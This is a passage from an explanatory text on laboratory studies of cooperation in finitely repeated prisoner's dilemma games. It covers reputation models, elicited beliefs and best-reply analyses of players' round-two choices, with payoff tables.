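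Embrey and colleagues estimated how each player learned from experience, then simulated 1,000 matches. Cooperation in the easy eight-round game kept falling, but so slowly that the first-round rate could stay above 80 percent long after a laboratory session would have ended. In the other three games, it quickly dropped below 10 percent. The payoffs mattered more than who was playing. When the simulation gave players from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 matches.

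Embrey and colleagues can't rule out that cooperation would eventually settle above zero. Mao and co-authors argued in 2017 that "resilient cooperators" can stabilize cooperation in the long run. If they are right, Ann would always have some reason to think that Ben might be one.

### Does reputation explain it?

Andreoni and Miller tested Kreps and colleagues' model, in which self-interested players build a reputation by imitating tit-for-tat. They varied whether players could build a reputation and how likely players thought it was that their opponent was irrational or altruistic. They report that the players' responses strongly supported the model's prediction. Embrey and colleagues' figures for Andreoni and Miller's ten-round games also fit the prediction. First-round cooperation rose from 36 percent in the first match to 86 percent in the last, while last-round cooperation fell from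 14 percent to none, as we would expect if players were cooperating for what they could gain later.

Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments, by Reuben and Suetens and by Cabral and co-authors, designed to separate strategic cooperation from simple reciprocity. Both found that people cooperated mainly for strategic reasons. This also makes it more likely that someone like Ben is cooperating to gain something in later rounds, rather than returning favors out of habit.

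The model describes players' beliefs less well. In its simplest form, it assumes a fixed, known chance that an opponent is a committed cooperator, but Embrey and colleagues found that players' beliefs changed considerably from match to match. They also found nobody who cooperated unconditionally, as even the most cooperative player defected at least 34 times. When they removed the most cooperative players from their simulations, cooperation unraveled only somewhat faster. So the doubt that supports cooperation seems to be mostly about when an opponent will stop cooperating, and only partly about whether he is a committed cooperator.

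### Beliefs measured round by round

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) used the easy eight-round game again as their finite game. The players were 158 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 11 to 13 matches. From the fifth match on, players chose a move in each round and then, before seeing the opponent's, rated from 0 to 100 how likely the opponent was to cooperate. The payment rule rewarded honest answers. Asking about beliefs doesn't seem to have changed behavior, since cooperation rates were about the same as in the earlier experiment with this game.

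Aoyagi and colleagues found that players' forecasts were accurate on average, with expected and actual cooperation differing by less than one percentage point over all eight rounds of the later matches. Even after seven rounds of mutual cooperation, players put the chance of cooperation in round eight below 60 percent. Other players, who faced the same payoffs in a game with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, put it above 95 percent after the same seven rounds. So people understand that a known last round makes cooperation less likely, even if they don't reason backward from it to round one.

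Players were too optimistic near the end of the game. After six rounds of mutual cooperation, they overestimated the chance of cooperation in round seven by 13 percentage points, because they foresaw only about 60 percent of the drop from the previous round. Most groups of players underestimated how many others would stop cooperating before they did. This fits conversations that the economists John Kagel and Peter McGee recorded between teammates when teams of two played the game. The teams reasoned backward a little way but didn't allow for their opponents doing the same.

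### Were the players' strategies best replies?

Aoyagi and colleagues separately estimated which strategy each player used and which strategies that player expected others to use. About 38 percent of play came from strategies that were exact best replies to the player's beliefs. Another 39 percent came from strategies that would earn roughly 85 to 90 percent of what a best reply would, counting only points above mutual defection. These estimates depend on a list of ten strategies and assume that players update their beliefs by the rules of probability, but sorting the players in a simpler way gave similar results.

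The main exception was the 12 percent who always defected. They said they expected most opponents to cooperate for several rounds, and given those beliefs, constant defection would earn them only 29 percent of what a best reply would. They played as the standard argument recommends but did not believe its conclusion that their opponents would always defect too. If they wanted points, they were the least rational group in the experiment. Some may have cared more about not being exploited or about finishing ahead of their opponent.

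Players' optimism about how long others will cooperate explains most of the remaining gap between their behavior and the best possible play. The most profitable strategy against the actual mixture of players was to cooperate through round five and defect from round six, but about 80 percent of players held beliefs that made cooperating longer the best reply. Cooperating through round six, the most common plan, still earned 97 percent as much as the best strategy. Players who lose so little by defecting one round late have little reason to change, which slows the unraveling of cooperation.

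Most players expected their opponents to cooperate in round one, and they were right. Most of the cooperation in this game was therefore rational in the limited sense that people chose well given what they expected. The results don't contradict the theorems about common belief in rationality, because the players evidently didn't have that belief.

### Round two after a one-sided first round

Ann defected because she was certain Ben would too, so his cooperation would surprise her. In the easy eight-round game, however, over 80 percent of players cooperated in the first round, and those who defected expected cooperation about as much as those who cooperated. A typical first-round defector was therefore trying to exploit an opponent, and wasn't surprised when the opponent cooperated. The unexpected first move in these experiments was usually a defection.

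After first rounds in which one player cooperated and the other defected, the cooperators lowered their estimate of the opponent's chance of cooperating by more than 40 percentage points. The defectors became just as pessimistic about their opponents, and seem to have expected punishment.

Players had to learn how likely cooperation was after each first-round outcome. Aoyagi and colleagues' *Online Appendix for Beliefs in Repeated Games* divides the actual chance into low, middle and high thirds, and reports how often players' estimates fell in the correct third.

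| First round | Correct third, early matches | Correct third, late matches |
|---|---|---|
| She defected, he cooperated (Ann's position) | 16% | 66% |
| He cooperated, she defected (Ben's position) | 63% | 67% |
| Both cooperated | 87% | 91% |

At first, people in Ann's position were thus the worst at judging their opponents. Even in the later matches, only 7 percent of them gave estimates within ten percentage points of the true chance.

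We can use the estimated strategies to work out what a player who defected in round one, and whose opponent cooperated, should have done in round two. About 86 percent of play came from strategies that cooperate first, and the table shows how these would treat her. Her totals cover rounds two to eight and do not account for the 6 percent of moves that deviated from the estimated strategies.

| What he does after her first-round defection | Share of first-round cooperators | Her points if she always defects | Her points if she cooperates in round two, then through round seven as long as he does |
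|---|---|---|---|
| Defects for the rest of the game | 79% | 273 | 256 |
| Copies her previous move | 10% | 273 | 280 |
| Forgives one defection, but not two in a row | 7% | 297 | 369 |
| Always cooperates | 3% | 441 | 369 |
| Average | | 281 | 270 |

She does better to defect, by about 11 points. Cooperating in return is worthwhile only against opponents who forgive a single defection, and they are too rare. If all other opponents defected for the rest of the game, she would need a 19 percent chance of meeting a forgiving one to make cooperating worthwhile.

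Backward induction also implies that Ann should defect, but for a different reason. Here the reason is that she lost most of what cooperation could have brought her when she defected in round one, since most of the people who cooperated would have gone on cooperating if she hadn't defected. This calculation applies to a group in which nearly everyone cooperates at the start, and may not hold where a cooperative first move is rare. The few who cooperate first in such a group may expect a defection and be prepared to put up with it. The difficult four-round game comes closer to that situation, but Embrey and colleagues don't report round-two moves separately for pairs in which only one player cooperated.

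We can use the same estimates to judge whether Ben should cooperate again after Ann has defected. About 15 percent of play came from strategies that defect first. Most of that was constant defection, but a fifth came from "suspicious tit-for-tat", which defects in round one and then copies the opponent's previous move, so a player using it is a kind of Follower. If Ann is a Follower, Ben gains 72 points by cooperating again rather than always defecting from then on. If she always defects, he loses 17. He breaks even at a 19 percent chance of a Follower, and the estimated chance is 20 percent, so in this group the two choices had nearly the same expected payoff. The 20 percent estimate rests on the play of about five people out of 158 and could easily be wrong in either direction.
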